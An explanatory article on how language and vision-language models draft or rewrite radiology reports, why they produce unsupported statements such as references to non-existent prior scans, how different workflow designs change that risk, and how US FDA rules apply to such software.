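# Language models in medical imaging reports and the risk of fabricated clinical content

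## Radiology reports, language models and fabricated statements

A radiology report is a written account of a medical scan by a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading such images. Other doctors use the report to decide how to treat the patient. Hospitals and software companies are now adding language models to this work. Some models reword what a radiologist has dictated, and others draft the report from the scan itself. Both kinds can produce fluent statements that nothing in the scan or the dictation supports, usually called hallucinations. A hallucination in a medical record can lead to unnecessary treatment or hide an illness.

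### From the scanner to the patient's record

When a patient arrives at a hospital short of breath, a doctor might order a chest X-ray in the hospital's main computer system. The order passes to the radiology information system, which the department uses for appointments, worklists and reports. The X-ray machine sends its images to the picture archive (PACS), which stores them and displays them on workstations around the hospital. *Creating a Medical Imaging Workflow Based on FHIR, DICOMweb, and SVG* lists six systems that have to work together for this, covering ordering, scheduling, imaging, storing, inspecting and reporting.

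The radiologist opens the images on one monitor and the reporting software on another, and dictates. Speech recognition turns the dictation into text, which the radiologist corrects and signs. The signed report then goes back to the hospital's main system and into the patient's record.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* calls the final report "the definitive documentation" of the examination's results. It goes to the doctor who ordered the scan, who shares the duty to obtain the result and act on it. That doctor may well act on the report without opening the images. The patient can often read it online, sometimes before the doctor has called. Radiologists who read the patient's later scans may consult it too, so a false sentence in it can still mislead them after the original visit.

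A short report on this X-ray might read:

> Exam: Chest X-ray, two views.  
> History: 58-year-old woman, short of breath since yesterday.  
> Comparison: Chest X-ray of 4 March.  
> Findings: New small right pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion, unchanged. Heart size normal. No fracture.  
> Impression: New small right pneumothorax. Suggest repeat X-ray in six hours.  
> Communication: Radiologist telephoned Dr Shah at 14:20.

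A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and it can make the lung collapse. A pleural effusion is fluid in the same space. The findings describe what the image shows, including the normal parts. The impression is the short conclusion, and the patient guide *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report* calls it the most important part for the patient and the care team. The comparison line names the prior study, an earlier scan of the same patient, which is the only basis for the words "new" and "unchanged". The last line is included because radiologists telephone urgent results, and the College advises them to document the call, preferably in the report or the patient's record.

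Much of this report came from sources other than the image. The patient's history came with the imaging order, the comparison came from the archive, and the last line records a telephone call.

### How the models produce text

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how text continues. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next piece (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "no pleural effusion or", a model trained on radiology reports will give "pneumothorax" a high probability because radiologists often write that phrase. The procedure has no separate step that checks the finished sentence against the patient.

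*Advancements in Radiology Report Generation* (Mamdouh, Attia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes programs that summarise existing report text from programs that write a report from the image. An LLM is enough for the first job, but the second needs a vision-language model (VLM), which adds an image encoder. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical VLM. Its encoder turns the X-ray into lists of numbers, and an adapter converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the report piece by piece, using the converted image, any background information on the patient and the instruction.

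Both the image and the report-writing patterns the model learned in training affect the probability of each next word. Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, write that VLMs can make errors both when analysing the image and when writing the text. A model that only rewrites dictation avoids the first kind of error, but it can still add to or distort what the radiologist dictated.

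### Why the models write unsupported statements

The most general explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare two tasks, writing valid statements and judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that a model which does badly at the second must also do badly at the first:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the same model's error rate when it judges whether statements are valid, on a test made up half of valid statements and half of errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and should be small after the initial training. The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. The paper's example is birthdays, where each person has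 one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly trained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

Later training could teach a model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. But most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to do well on them also train it to guess.

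This problem is not specific to radiology, but radiologists' reports are full of details that, like birthdays, a model cannot infer from the image alone, such as the date of the last scan or the name of the doctor on the telephone. In *LLM-RG4*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined about 16,900 training reports from MIMIC-CXR, the public collection of chest X-rays and reports used in much of this research. Each report came with a single image and no earlier examination. By their automatic classifier, 40% of these reports still made a comparison with an earlier scan, 16% mentioned an earlier procedure and 4.6% mentioned a communication with another doctor. The radiologists had good reason to include these details. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) points out that "unchanged" is appropriate when the writer has the prior study, but becomes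 a hallucination when a model reproduces it without one.

*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) described the problem as common to all the report generators of the time. Later studies support this. Wang and colleagues tested six earlier models on single images and found that 55% to 92% of their reports included content that could not be inferred from the image. Banerjee and colleagues searched their own model's reports for words such as "stable" and "interval", and 52% contained at least one. This search overcounts somewhat; when a radiologist or trainee read a sample of 33 reports, the figure was 33%. A line such as "cardiac size is unchanged" not only makes a false comparison but also fails to tell the reader whether the heart is enlarged.

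The best evidence that the training text causes these hallucinations comes from experiments in cleaning it. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) reports a model that referred to unseen earlier reports in 43% of its output. When the researchers deleted sentences with such references from the training reports and retrained the model, these hallucinations fell by 99.8%, though a score for clinical accuracy also dropped by 4%. Wang and colleagues trained a model on rewritten reports, and only 1.5% of the reports it generated contained such references. Banerjee and colleagues found that further training an existing model on cleaned reports did not help, perhaps because GPT-4, which did the cleaning, had removed only about 60% of the references. They reduced the share of reports with a reference to between 21% and 27%, depending on the variant, by training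 the model on pairs of reports, one with the reference and one without, and rewarding it for preferring the second.

Frequency also affects the medical findings. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave six models 856 chest X-rays from the same collection. The models most often invented lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%), which are all common. They most often missed a widened central chest (79.8%), fractures (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%), which are much rarer. For example, 275 of the images showed an effusion and 21 a pneumothorax. Wang and Li attribute this pattern to the mix of findings in the training data. This is a plausible inference, but they did not test it by varying the training data, and the makers of the commercial models disclose little about theirs. The 2023 study offers some support, because the researchers knew what their model was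 trained on. The findings it reported were more often right if they were common in the training data. The two results are compatible, since a model can invent more effusions than fractures and still be right more often when it reports an effusion than when it reports a fracture.

A VLM can also underuse the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows formally that when the question alone gives away most of the answer, a model that ignores the image can score close to the best achievable in training, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish it from one that uses the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested for this by swapping X-rays while keeping the question fixed. Of five multimodal models, one answered "yes" to everything, and another changed its answers regardless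 of whether the new image showed the finding. The other three used the image, but when the new X-ray required the opposite answer, they still repeated about half of their originally correct answers.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images that had not been supplied. The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, across medical and everyday subjects. The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from a nonexistent chest X-ray. "Normal" was among its most frequent answers, but it gave more diagnoses of disease in total. An unnoticed upload failure in a hospital would create the same situation.

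### Fabricated statements, false positives and omissions

Suppose a VLM receives only the two images used for the sample report. If its draft includes the line about telephoning Dr Shah, that line is a fabricated statement, even if the call took place, because nothing in the input could support it. If the draft reports a rib fracture but the ribs are intact, the fracture is a false-positive finding. If the draft leaves out the pneumothorax, that is an omission. Wang and Li warn that an invented pneumothorax could lead a doctor to insert an unnecessary chest tube, and that an omitted effusion could delay drainage.

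The categories are harder to separate in practice. A false positive may be invented, or it may come from misreading something in the image, such as a skin fold that resembles the edge of a lung, and the sentence in the draft is the same in both cases. False reassurance, such as a draft that wrongly states "no pneumothorax", does more harm than failing to mention the finding, because the referring doctor will assume that somebody checked. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, count such normal statements as hallucinations when the image does not support them and leave omissions aside, whereas Wang and Li treat omission as a type of hallucination.

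### Older software and human readers

AI was common in radiology before language models. *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* counts more than 200 commercial products with European approval by December 2023. Detection tools usually look for a particular abnormality and show the result in a separate window, and the radiologist adds it to the report by hand. Other tools move urgent scans up the reading list. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) describes one hospital deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19.

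A tool that answers one question can make two kinds of error, false alarms and missed abnormalities, and a hospital can count both. Software that writes free text can be wrong about anything a sentence can express. Restricting a model to a fixed list of findings limits what it can invent but does not help it detect more abnormalities. Wang and Li tested one such model, BiomedCLIP, which only matches the image against the list. It made errors on 7.6% of normal X-rays, compared with 43% to 89% for the five models that write freely, though some of that gap is due to the test, which asked for possible diagnoses even where nothing was wrong. On X-rays with a single abnormality, BiomedCLIP erred 81% of the time, and more than half of all its errors were omissions.

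Reports written by people also contain errors. El Rai and colleagues cite a group of cancer patients in whom radiologists had missed 44.8% of incidental pulmonary emboli (blood clots in the lungs visible on a scan done for another reason). After software began to flag these scans, the figure was 2.6%. A model's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without radiologists' error rate on the same cases. Lotfinia and colleagues tested both on yes-or-no questions about 200 chest X-rays. The right answer was "yes" for half of them, so guessing would score 50%. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the automated systems scored between 50% and 73%.

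Comparisons between models and radiologists depend on the quality of the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public part of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. It beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average on the held-out questions.

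## Choosing where the language model goes

A hospital can add a language model at three points between the scan and the signed report. A text-to-text component rewrites what the radiologist has dictated and never receives the image. A findings-to-text component turns the results of detection or measurement programs into report sentences. An image-to-text component is a VLM that drafts the report directly from the scan. Each design gives the model different input, so each allows different false statements. To compare them, suppose the X-ray from the sample report, which shows a new right pneumothorax and an unchanged left effusion, goes through all three.

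### Rewriting the dictation

In a text-to-text design, the radiologist reads the X-ray and dictates the findings as before. The software sends that text to an LLM, which returns an impression, the findings sorted into the fields of a structured report, or a plain-language summary for the patient. The radiologist corrects the result and signs it.

Microsoft's manual page *Smart Impression* describes a feature of PowerScribe One, the company's reporting program. When the radiologist presses a button or gives a voice command, the software inserts a draft impression in the radiologist's usual style. It also fills in the recommendations field if the template has one.

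For the sample X-ray, the model's input is four short statements: new small right pneumothorax; small left effusion, unchanged; heart size normal; no fracture. The model could write "left" for "right". It could attach "unchanged" to the pneumothorax, which would present a new problem as an old one, or leave the pneumothorax out of the impression. It could recommend a chest tube that the radiologist never mentioned. In a structured report with a field for the central chest, it could enter "normal" although the radiologist said nothing about that area. A patient summary might say that the lung leaked air after a fall, though nobody had mentioned one.

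The radiologist can catch all of these by comparing two short texts, one of which is still fresh in their mind. But the model cannot detect what the radiologist missed on the image. It also passes on mistakes in the dictation. If speech recognition drops the "no" from "no fracture", even an impression that is faithful to the dictated text will include a fracture.

An impression can also be wrong because of when the software writes it. Smart Impression's automatic mode, which is not the default, drafts the impression only once. If the radiologist later notices a pneumothorax and adds it to the findings, the impression will still omit it unless the radiologist asks for a new draft. The generated text also replaces anything already in the impression field, including conclusions the radiologist dictated.

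The more of a report the model has to write, the more it can fabricate. Hardner (2026) describes two products from the company Rad AI. The older one, Impressions, condenses dictated findings, and the company says it saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. The newer one drafts a full report from a few spoken words and can fill in findings from earlier examinations. If the radiologist said only "small right pneumothorax, otherwise no change", the model would have to write the sentences about the heart, the bones and the effusion. Copying the effusion from the March report would happen to be right for this patient but wrong for one whose fluid had cleared since then.

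### Turning detection results into sentences

A findings-to-text design starts with the image, but the language model does not look at it. One or more detection programs examine the scan and return results in a fixed form. For the sample X-ray these might be:

> Pneumothorax, right: present (0.91)  
> Pleural effusion, left: present (0.84)  
> Enlarged heart: absent (0.12)

The numbers are the programs' scores for each finding. The component converts the results into sentences and puts them in the matching parts of the radiologist's template. It can use a fixed sentence for each result or have a language model write the sentences.

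If a detection program wrongly detects a pneumothorax, the draft will report one, whether it uses a fixed sentence or one written by a language model. A language model can also add errors of its own. The results above give no size and no comparison with the March X-ray, but radiologists usually write both, so a model may add "small" or "new" without any basis in the results. A fixed sentence such as "Right pneumothorax" avoids these additions.

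The template can also introduce false statements. Many radiologists use templates that already contain normal sentences, such as "No effusion or pneumothorax" and "No fracture", and change them when they see something abnormal. If the component adds the pneumothorax without deleting the normal sentence, the draft contradicts itself, which is at least easy to notice. A false "No fracture" is harder to notice. None of the programs in this example checks for fractures, so the sentence stays in the draft and looks like a result, although nothing has yet examined the ribs.

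HOPPR Presto, on sale since June 2026, follows this design. According to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026), it takes findings from AI models that the radiology practice selects and puts them in each radiologist's own template. It also sorts dictated text into the template and copies in measurements from bone-density images, scanned documents and ultrasound worksheets. But Presto also accepts any vision-language model. A practice that connects one may be buying an image-to-text system, which gives the model more freedom, so a hospital that uses Presto could have either design.

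How a finding enters the report also matters. Microsoft's *Workflow Integrations* describes two arrangements for PowerScribe: the software either inserts AI findings directly into the report, where the radiologist edits or deletes them, or shows them one at a time for the radiologist to accept or reject. Under direct insertion, a false pneumothorax that the radiologist misses stays in the report. Individual review keeps it out unless the radiologist accepts it, though a hurried radiologist may still do that. Radiologists can also check where a finding came from by opening a viewer that shows the AI's markings on the image.

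Checking for more findings makes a draft report more useful but also creates more chances for error. *First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT* (Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis for 63 findings and puts draft text into a structured template. If each check raised a false alarm on 1% of scans, independently of the others, 47% of drafts would contain at least one false finding (1 − 0.99⁶³). The 1% is an illustration, not the system's measured rate.

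Rajpurkar and colleagues had seven radiologists read 50 scans each, switching every five scans between working with and without the AI draft. For acute conditions that were present, the readers agreed with the consensus 86% of the time with the draft and 63% without it. For conditions that were absent, the figures were 98% and 97%. The readers also found the work less demanding with the draft. But the consensus for each reader came from the other readers' reports, and some of those readers had probably used the same draft, so part of the improvement may be agreement with the software. Every scan also contained at least one acute finding, so the test reveals little about normal scans, where any acute finding in a draft would be false.

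### Filling in a report by rules

Some reports need no language model. A bone-density scan (DEXA) produces an image with the measurements printed on it, and much of the radiologist's work is to copy those numbers into a report, assign a category and compare the result with the last scan.

AuntMinnie's *AI system cuts DEXA turnaround time, improves reports* describes how a team at Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia automated reporting for DEXA (bone density) scans. The software uses character recognition to read the numbers off the image, and rules turn them into a complete draft. One number is the T-score, which compares the patient's bone density with that of a healthy young adult. Under the usual definition, a score of −2.5 or lower means osteoporosis, and a program can apply that rule the same way every time.

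The team compared drafts and earlier manual reports with the source images, using 100 examples per site. At two academic sites, 99.9% of the numbers in the drafts were right, against 99.4% in the manual reports. At two community sites, all the drafts were complete, compared with 45% of the manual reports. The median time to create a report fell from 3.48 to 0.87 minutes at the academic sites and from 1.42 to 0.63 minutes at the community sites.

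The time from scan to signature fell much further at the community sites, from about 134 hours to 42. Saving 47 seconds of writing cannot directly explain that drop. Radiologists may have picked up these scans sooner once the reports took less time to write, or something else may have changed between the two periods.

This software can still misread a digit or compare the wrong scans, but it cannot invent a fracture or a telephone call, because no rule produces such a sentence. The approach works because the report consists almost entirely of numbers already on the image. A chest X-ray, by contrast, does not have the size of a pneumothorax printed on it. The same approach could still fill in the date of the prior study or the name of the examination in a chest report, so a hospital has little reason to let a language model generate those.

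### Drafting from the image

In an image-to-text design, the scan goes straight to a VLM, often with the reason for the examination and sometimes with a prior study. The model drafts the findings, and usually the impression, before the radiologist begins. The radiologist then reads the scan, checks the draft against it, edits the draft and signs the report.

The model could write almost any false sentence here. On the sample X-ray, it could miss the pneumothorax and write "no pneumothorax", or mistake overlapping shadows for a broken rib. It could call the effusion "unchanged" without having the March X-ray, and even with that X-ray it could compare the two images wrongly. It could also add the telephone call to Dr Shah. There is no dictation to check the draft against, so the radiologist can only check it by reading the scan.

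*Using Large Language Models To Translate Machine Results To Human Results* (2025) lists further drawbacks of models that generate text directly from images. These models need large collections of images paired with reports, often struggle with rare diseases, and give little indication of which part of the image led to which sentence. A detection program that marks the suspected pneumothorax on the image avoids the last problem.

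Developers are trying to reduce these weaknesses. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, by Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, describes a model for X-rays and mammograms that Harrison.ai trained on about 6.5 million studies. The developers gave it extra examples of under-represented diseases so that it would not lean towards the common ones. When the model writes, they use a method inspired by contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next word to favour words that the input supports. For report writing, the company can combine the model with its other models, so the designs overlap here too. Harrison.ai has released the model for research only.

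Language models connect to the reporting software in different ways. Microsoft's *AI draft in Dragon Copilot (radiologists)* describes a setup in which another company's model writes a draft that appears in a separate tab, and the radiologist copies the useful parts into the report. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes Janus-Pro-CXR, a Chinese system for chest X-rays that runs on its own computer. It receives the image and a basic history over the local network and, within about three seconds, returns a report for the radiologist to paste in. Copying adds a step, but it keeps any text the radiologist doesn't copy out of the patient's record.

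Aidoc's First Read, which the company still classes as investigational, drafts reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives the company's preliminary figures from more than 20,000 cases. Independent radiologists, who did not know which reports had involved First Read, found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with it and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%. These results are encouraging, but they cover only reports that a radiologist had finished, so they do not show how many false statements were in the drafts and removed by the radiologist.

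### The Northwestern system

Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, built its own image-to-text model. Unlike most earlier models, it drafts reports on X-rays of any part of the body. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed its use in everyday care from November 2023 to April 2024.

The model joins an image encoder with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a text decoder with 125 million. Both are much smaller than general-purpose language models, which have billions. The software places one earlier X-ray on the left half of a square image and the current X-ray on the right. A short text prompt gives the radiologist's name, the procedure, the reason for the examination, and the type and age of the comparison study. The name presumably helps the model match each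 radiologist's writing style, since the training reports came from the same hospitals.

Huang and colleagues show an example of a patient with a painful right knee and an earlier X-ray from the previous five weeks. The draft describes an artificial joint in the expected position, rules out a fracture, and states that a large piece of bone is "redemonstrated" at the back of the joint. The word means the piece was visible before, and here the model had the earlier X-ray for comparison.

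When a patient's X-ray is complete, a server collects the images and clinical data from the hospital's record system. The model writes a draft report in a median of three seconds, and the draft then appears as a template in PowerScribe. Radiologists can select and edit the draft or dictate as usual. A database stores the draft, the signed report and the time the radiologist spent on it.

Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using the draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported just before they started using it. They matched the two sets for the proportion of chest X-rays and excluded reports that a trainee had helped write. Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 29.4 seconds (15.5%). The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Removing any one radiologist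 from the analysis did not change the overall result.

This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment. The researchers found no evidence that a control group of radiologists who never used the model became faster over the same period, which makes a general speed-up across the department a less likely explanation. But radiologists could ignore the draft when it looked poor or the case was difficult, and such cases would not count as assisted. The study also included few radiologists, 12 for chest X-rays and 15 for the rest, and some contributed far more reports than others. For chest X-rays, the middle half of the radiologists ranged from 49 to 938 reports each.

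The radiologists changed the drafts quite heavily. The median word error rate was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays, or 31 and 63 word changes per 100 words of draft. This rate counts all wording changes, whether or not they correct medical errors. Replacing "small" with "tiny" and replacing "left" with "right" each count as one change, though only the second might alter the treatment. Huang and colleagues did not publish a count of fabrications, but someone could make one by comparing the drafts and signed reports in the hospital's database.

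They had radiologists review 800 signed reports, half of them written with the draft, without telling them which were which. The reviewers rated clinical accuracy on a four-point scale and found no significant difference (P = 0.41). Nor was there a significant difference in the rates of omissions or of extraneous content, the category closest to fabrication. The difference in text quality was also not significant, although it was close to the usual threshold (P = 0.06). The review makes a large drop in quality unlikely, but it could easily miss a rare and serious problem. If the draft caused one dangerous error in every 1,000 reports, a sample of 400 would have a two-in-three chance of containing none.

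Corrections after signing were equally rare in both groups, with 16 before the model and 17 with it. This is somewhat reassuring, but mistakes are corrected only if somebody notices them.

A separate test from February to April 2024 offers some direct evidence about the drafts. The researchers used the draft text to flag patients with an unexpected and urgent pneumothorax. The test ran in shadow mode, so the treating doctors did not see the alerts. The system flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays, and the radiologist's report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them. The other 22 were false alarms, probably because the draft described a pneumothorax that the radiologist did not find. The system caught 24 of the 33 cases that met the researchers' criteria for urgency. In the nine it missed, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax, although the radiologist had described eight of these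 as small, suspected or uncertain.

The flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists took 24.5 minutes to notify the treating team. The difference could have mattered a great deal for a few patients. Huang and colleagues describe one patient whom the emergency department sent home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax. The hospital called the patient back six hours later. Eight of the study's 14 authors reported patent applications, so replication by a hospital with no stake in the system would be valuable.

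The team has since extended the system to CT. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) summarises a conference presentation covering 52,230 CT studies, mostly of the brain, abdomen and pelvis. The same radiologists wrote the assisted reports, from January to April 2025, and the comparison reports, just before that period. The drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, nearly a quarter of the reporting time, with no difference in the rate of later corrections. This is again a before-and-after comparison, and the summary gives no count of false statements in the drafts.

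Healthcare Innovation's *Northwestern Medicine Develops Own Generative AI Tool for Radiology* mentions larger, unpublished gains of "up to 80%", and Samir Abboud, one of the study's authors, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) of gains of 40 to 50%. These figures are at the upper end of the range, and a hospital should plan with the averages. Hall (2026), in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, reports average efficiency gains of about 31% for X-rays, somewhat higher than Northwestern's, and 20% for CT. These averages cover eight million reports and come from the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies.

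### What speaks for each design

The best argument for text-to-text is that the radiologist reads the image without any suggestion from the software before the model writes anything. The radiologist can then check the output in seconds. Text-to-text may also save nearly as much time as image drafts. At Northwestern's average, image drafts would save 49 minutes for a radiologist who reports 100 X-rays in a shift, which is close to the hour that Rad AI advertises for its impressions. The two figures come from different kinds of work, and one is a company's own estimate, but they give a hospital reason to ask what the riskier design would add. The argument is weaker for patient summaries, because patients usually cannot tell whether a summary matches the report.

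Findings-to-text suits a hospital that wants a second look at the image and needs to know exactly what the software looks for. Staff can test each finding separately and switch off a detector that raises too many false alarms. If the draft uses fixed sentences, the wording adds no further risk. However, the draft covers only the findings on the list, and the hospital has to make sure that the template does not describe everything else as normal.

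These advantages shrink when a product combines the designs. Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026) describes one program that includes speech recognition, AI findings, measurements and generated impressions. In any such product, if a detector flags a pneumothorax that isn't there, the error can pass into the findings and then the impression. Because the two sections agree, a reader may take the error as confirmed.

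Image-to-text has the widest reach because it can describe abnormalities for which nobody has built a detector. It can also have a complete draft ready when the radiologist opens the case, and Aidoc's figures suggest that it may help radiologists notice things they would have missed. But its safety depends heavily on how the radiologist uses the draft. Abboud recommends reaching a conclusion about the patient before reading the draft. This preserves an independent reading of the image, which is the main protection against both invented findings and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion. Used this way, the draft saves writing time but very little reading time. A hospital that expects much larger savings should ask whether its radiologists would still be reading the whole image.

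## Checking what the system is permitted to do

The legal rules that apply to a system also depend on its design. In the United States, software that analyses a scan is a medical device, and a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Software that only rewrites a radiologist's text may not need authorisation. A hospital therefore has to find out what input each part of a product receives and what the regulator has authorised that part to do.

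### Images and text in American law

The dividing line comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which took some software that supports clinical decisions out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, or certain signals such as a heart tracing.
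2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

An image-to-text component fails the first criterion, even if a radiologist checks the draft carefully. A radiology report, by contrast, counts as medical information, which the FDA describes as the kind of information clinicians might discuss in a conversation about a patient. This distinction makes some sense, because a radiologist can check an impression far more easily than a draft made from the image.

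Whether software falls under the device rules depends on its input, which is only loosely related to its risk of fabricating findings. The bone-density software at Thomas Jefferson University Hospital reads printed numbers off an image, so on a literal reading it processes a medical image, although it is rule-based and cannot invent a fracture. An LLM that writes impressions may fall outside the device rules despite being able to invent one.

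The criteria also concern the software's intended use, so a generator does not become a medical device because it reports a nonexistent fracture. If a vendor calls its product "not a medical device", the hospital should assume that the FDA has never examined its error rate.

### Unsettled questions about impression generators

In January 2026, the FDA changed its position on software that gives a single, specific answer rather than a list of options. Its 2022 guidance had treated such software as a device. Under the new guidance, a specific diagnostic output still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

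One example in the FDA's updated guidance closely resembles an impression generator. The program analyses a radiologist's findings and proposes a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A health professional should then review, revise and finalise the summary. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey interviewed Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who said the FDA would have regulated this program under the earlier version and that the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases". Lotter also warned that the reviewer might not catch a wrong recommendation. The FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the change to the third criterion perhaps the most significant in the document, "but also a bit confusing".

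Part of the confusion is that the FDA has promised restraint without declaring these programs to be non-devices. The guidance is not binding, and the agency could change its mind without a new law. The exception also has limits that are hard to apply to a language model:

- **Sources.** The exception does not cover software that bases a diagnostic recommendation on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. If a model suggests a repeat X-ray in six hours, the advice might match a guideline, or it might reproduce the habits of the radiologists whose reports it learned from.
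- **A single appropriate option.** For a small pneumothorax, a doctor might reasonably wait, repeat the X-ray or drain the air. A generator that picks one of these may be outside the exception for this patient and inside it for the next.
- **Urgency.** Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA's examples of devices include a program that uses a radiologist's reported findings to decide whether to transfer a stroke patient. An impression generator handles collapsed lungs and routine follow-up alike, and it is unclear how much urgent work would make it a device.

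The FDA regards software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. Software that writes a plain-language summary advising the patient to come back for another X-ray could therefore count as a device, at least if no professional checks the summary first.

Findings-to-text components are even harder to classify. The FDA generally accepts the results of authorised devices as medical information if the hospital uses them as labelled, which might allow a language model to turn detection results into sentences. But the published example concerns a radiologist's findings, and a detector cleared to mark suspicious areas for a radiologist may not be cleared to put "Right pneumothorax" in a draft. A product such as HOPPR Presto, which accepts any vision-language model, could change legal category when a practice connects a different model.

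These questions affect many reports. According to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026), Rad AI expects its reporting products to cover more than 80 million examinations a year. Until the FDA settles these questions, a hospital can at least ask vendors for what is recommended under the fourth criterion: a plain description of how the developers built and tested the software, what data they used and what their studies found, and a warning to the user when an expected input is missing.

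### Breakthrough designation and authorisation

As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any product that drafts radiology reports directly from the image. Three companies have a Breakthrough Device Designation for such a product. Hall (2026) reported the first, for a chest X-ray model from Cognita, on 5 March in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*. Aidoc announced a designation for First Read on 25 June, and Harrison.ai announced one for its drafting software in late November.

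A company with a Breakthrough designation still has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. The designation provides more regular contact with the FDA, flexible trial design where appropriate, and priority review, according to Palmer (2026) in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that each development cycle now takes weeks instead of months. Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes the company's software as "for investigational use only" and adds that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. That figure probably understates a new product's chances, because it includes devices whose makers are still collecting evidence. Harrison.ai has obtained clearance for two of its four designated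 products.

A designation can also cover much less than the product does. Reuter (2026) reports in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that First Read would draft text on more than 100 findings, but a footnote to Aidoc's announcement (Aidoc, 2026) limits the designation to four life-threatening findings.

Hospitals are legally using these products anyway, as part of research. In June, Palmer found drafting tools in use at practices belonging to Radiology Partners, which owns Cognita, and at Aidoc's customers, in studies approved by an institutional review board (the committee that checks the ethics of research on people). Hartford HealthCare planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. The "investigational" label on Harrison.ai's software suggests that research was still the normal route in late November. A hospital offered a product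 for research should ask for the study protocol and the board's approval, and check that both cover its own patients and staff.

According to Palmer, companies cannot commercialise image-to-text tools without authorisation. Northwestern built its model for its own hospitals and had it in everyday use from 2023. It is less clear how far the same requirements apply to a hospital that writes software for its own patients, and none of the examples in the FDA's guidance covers that case.

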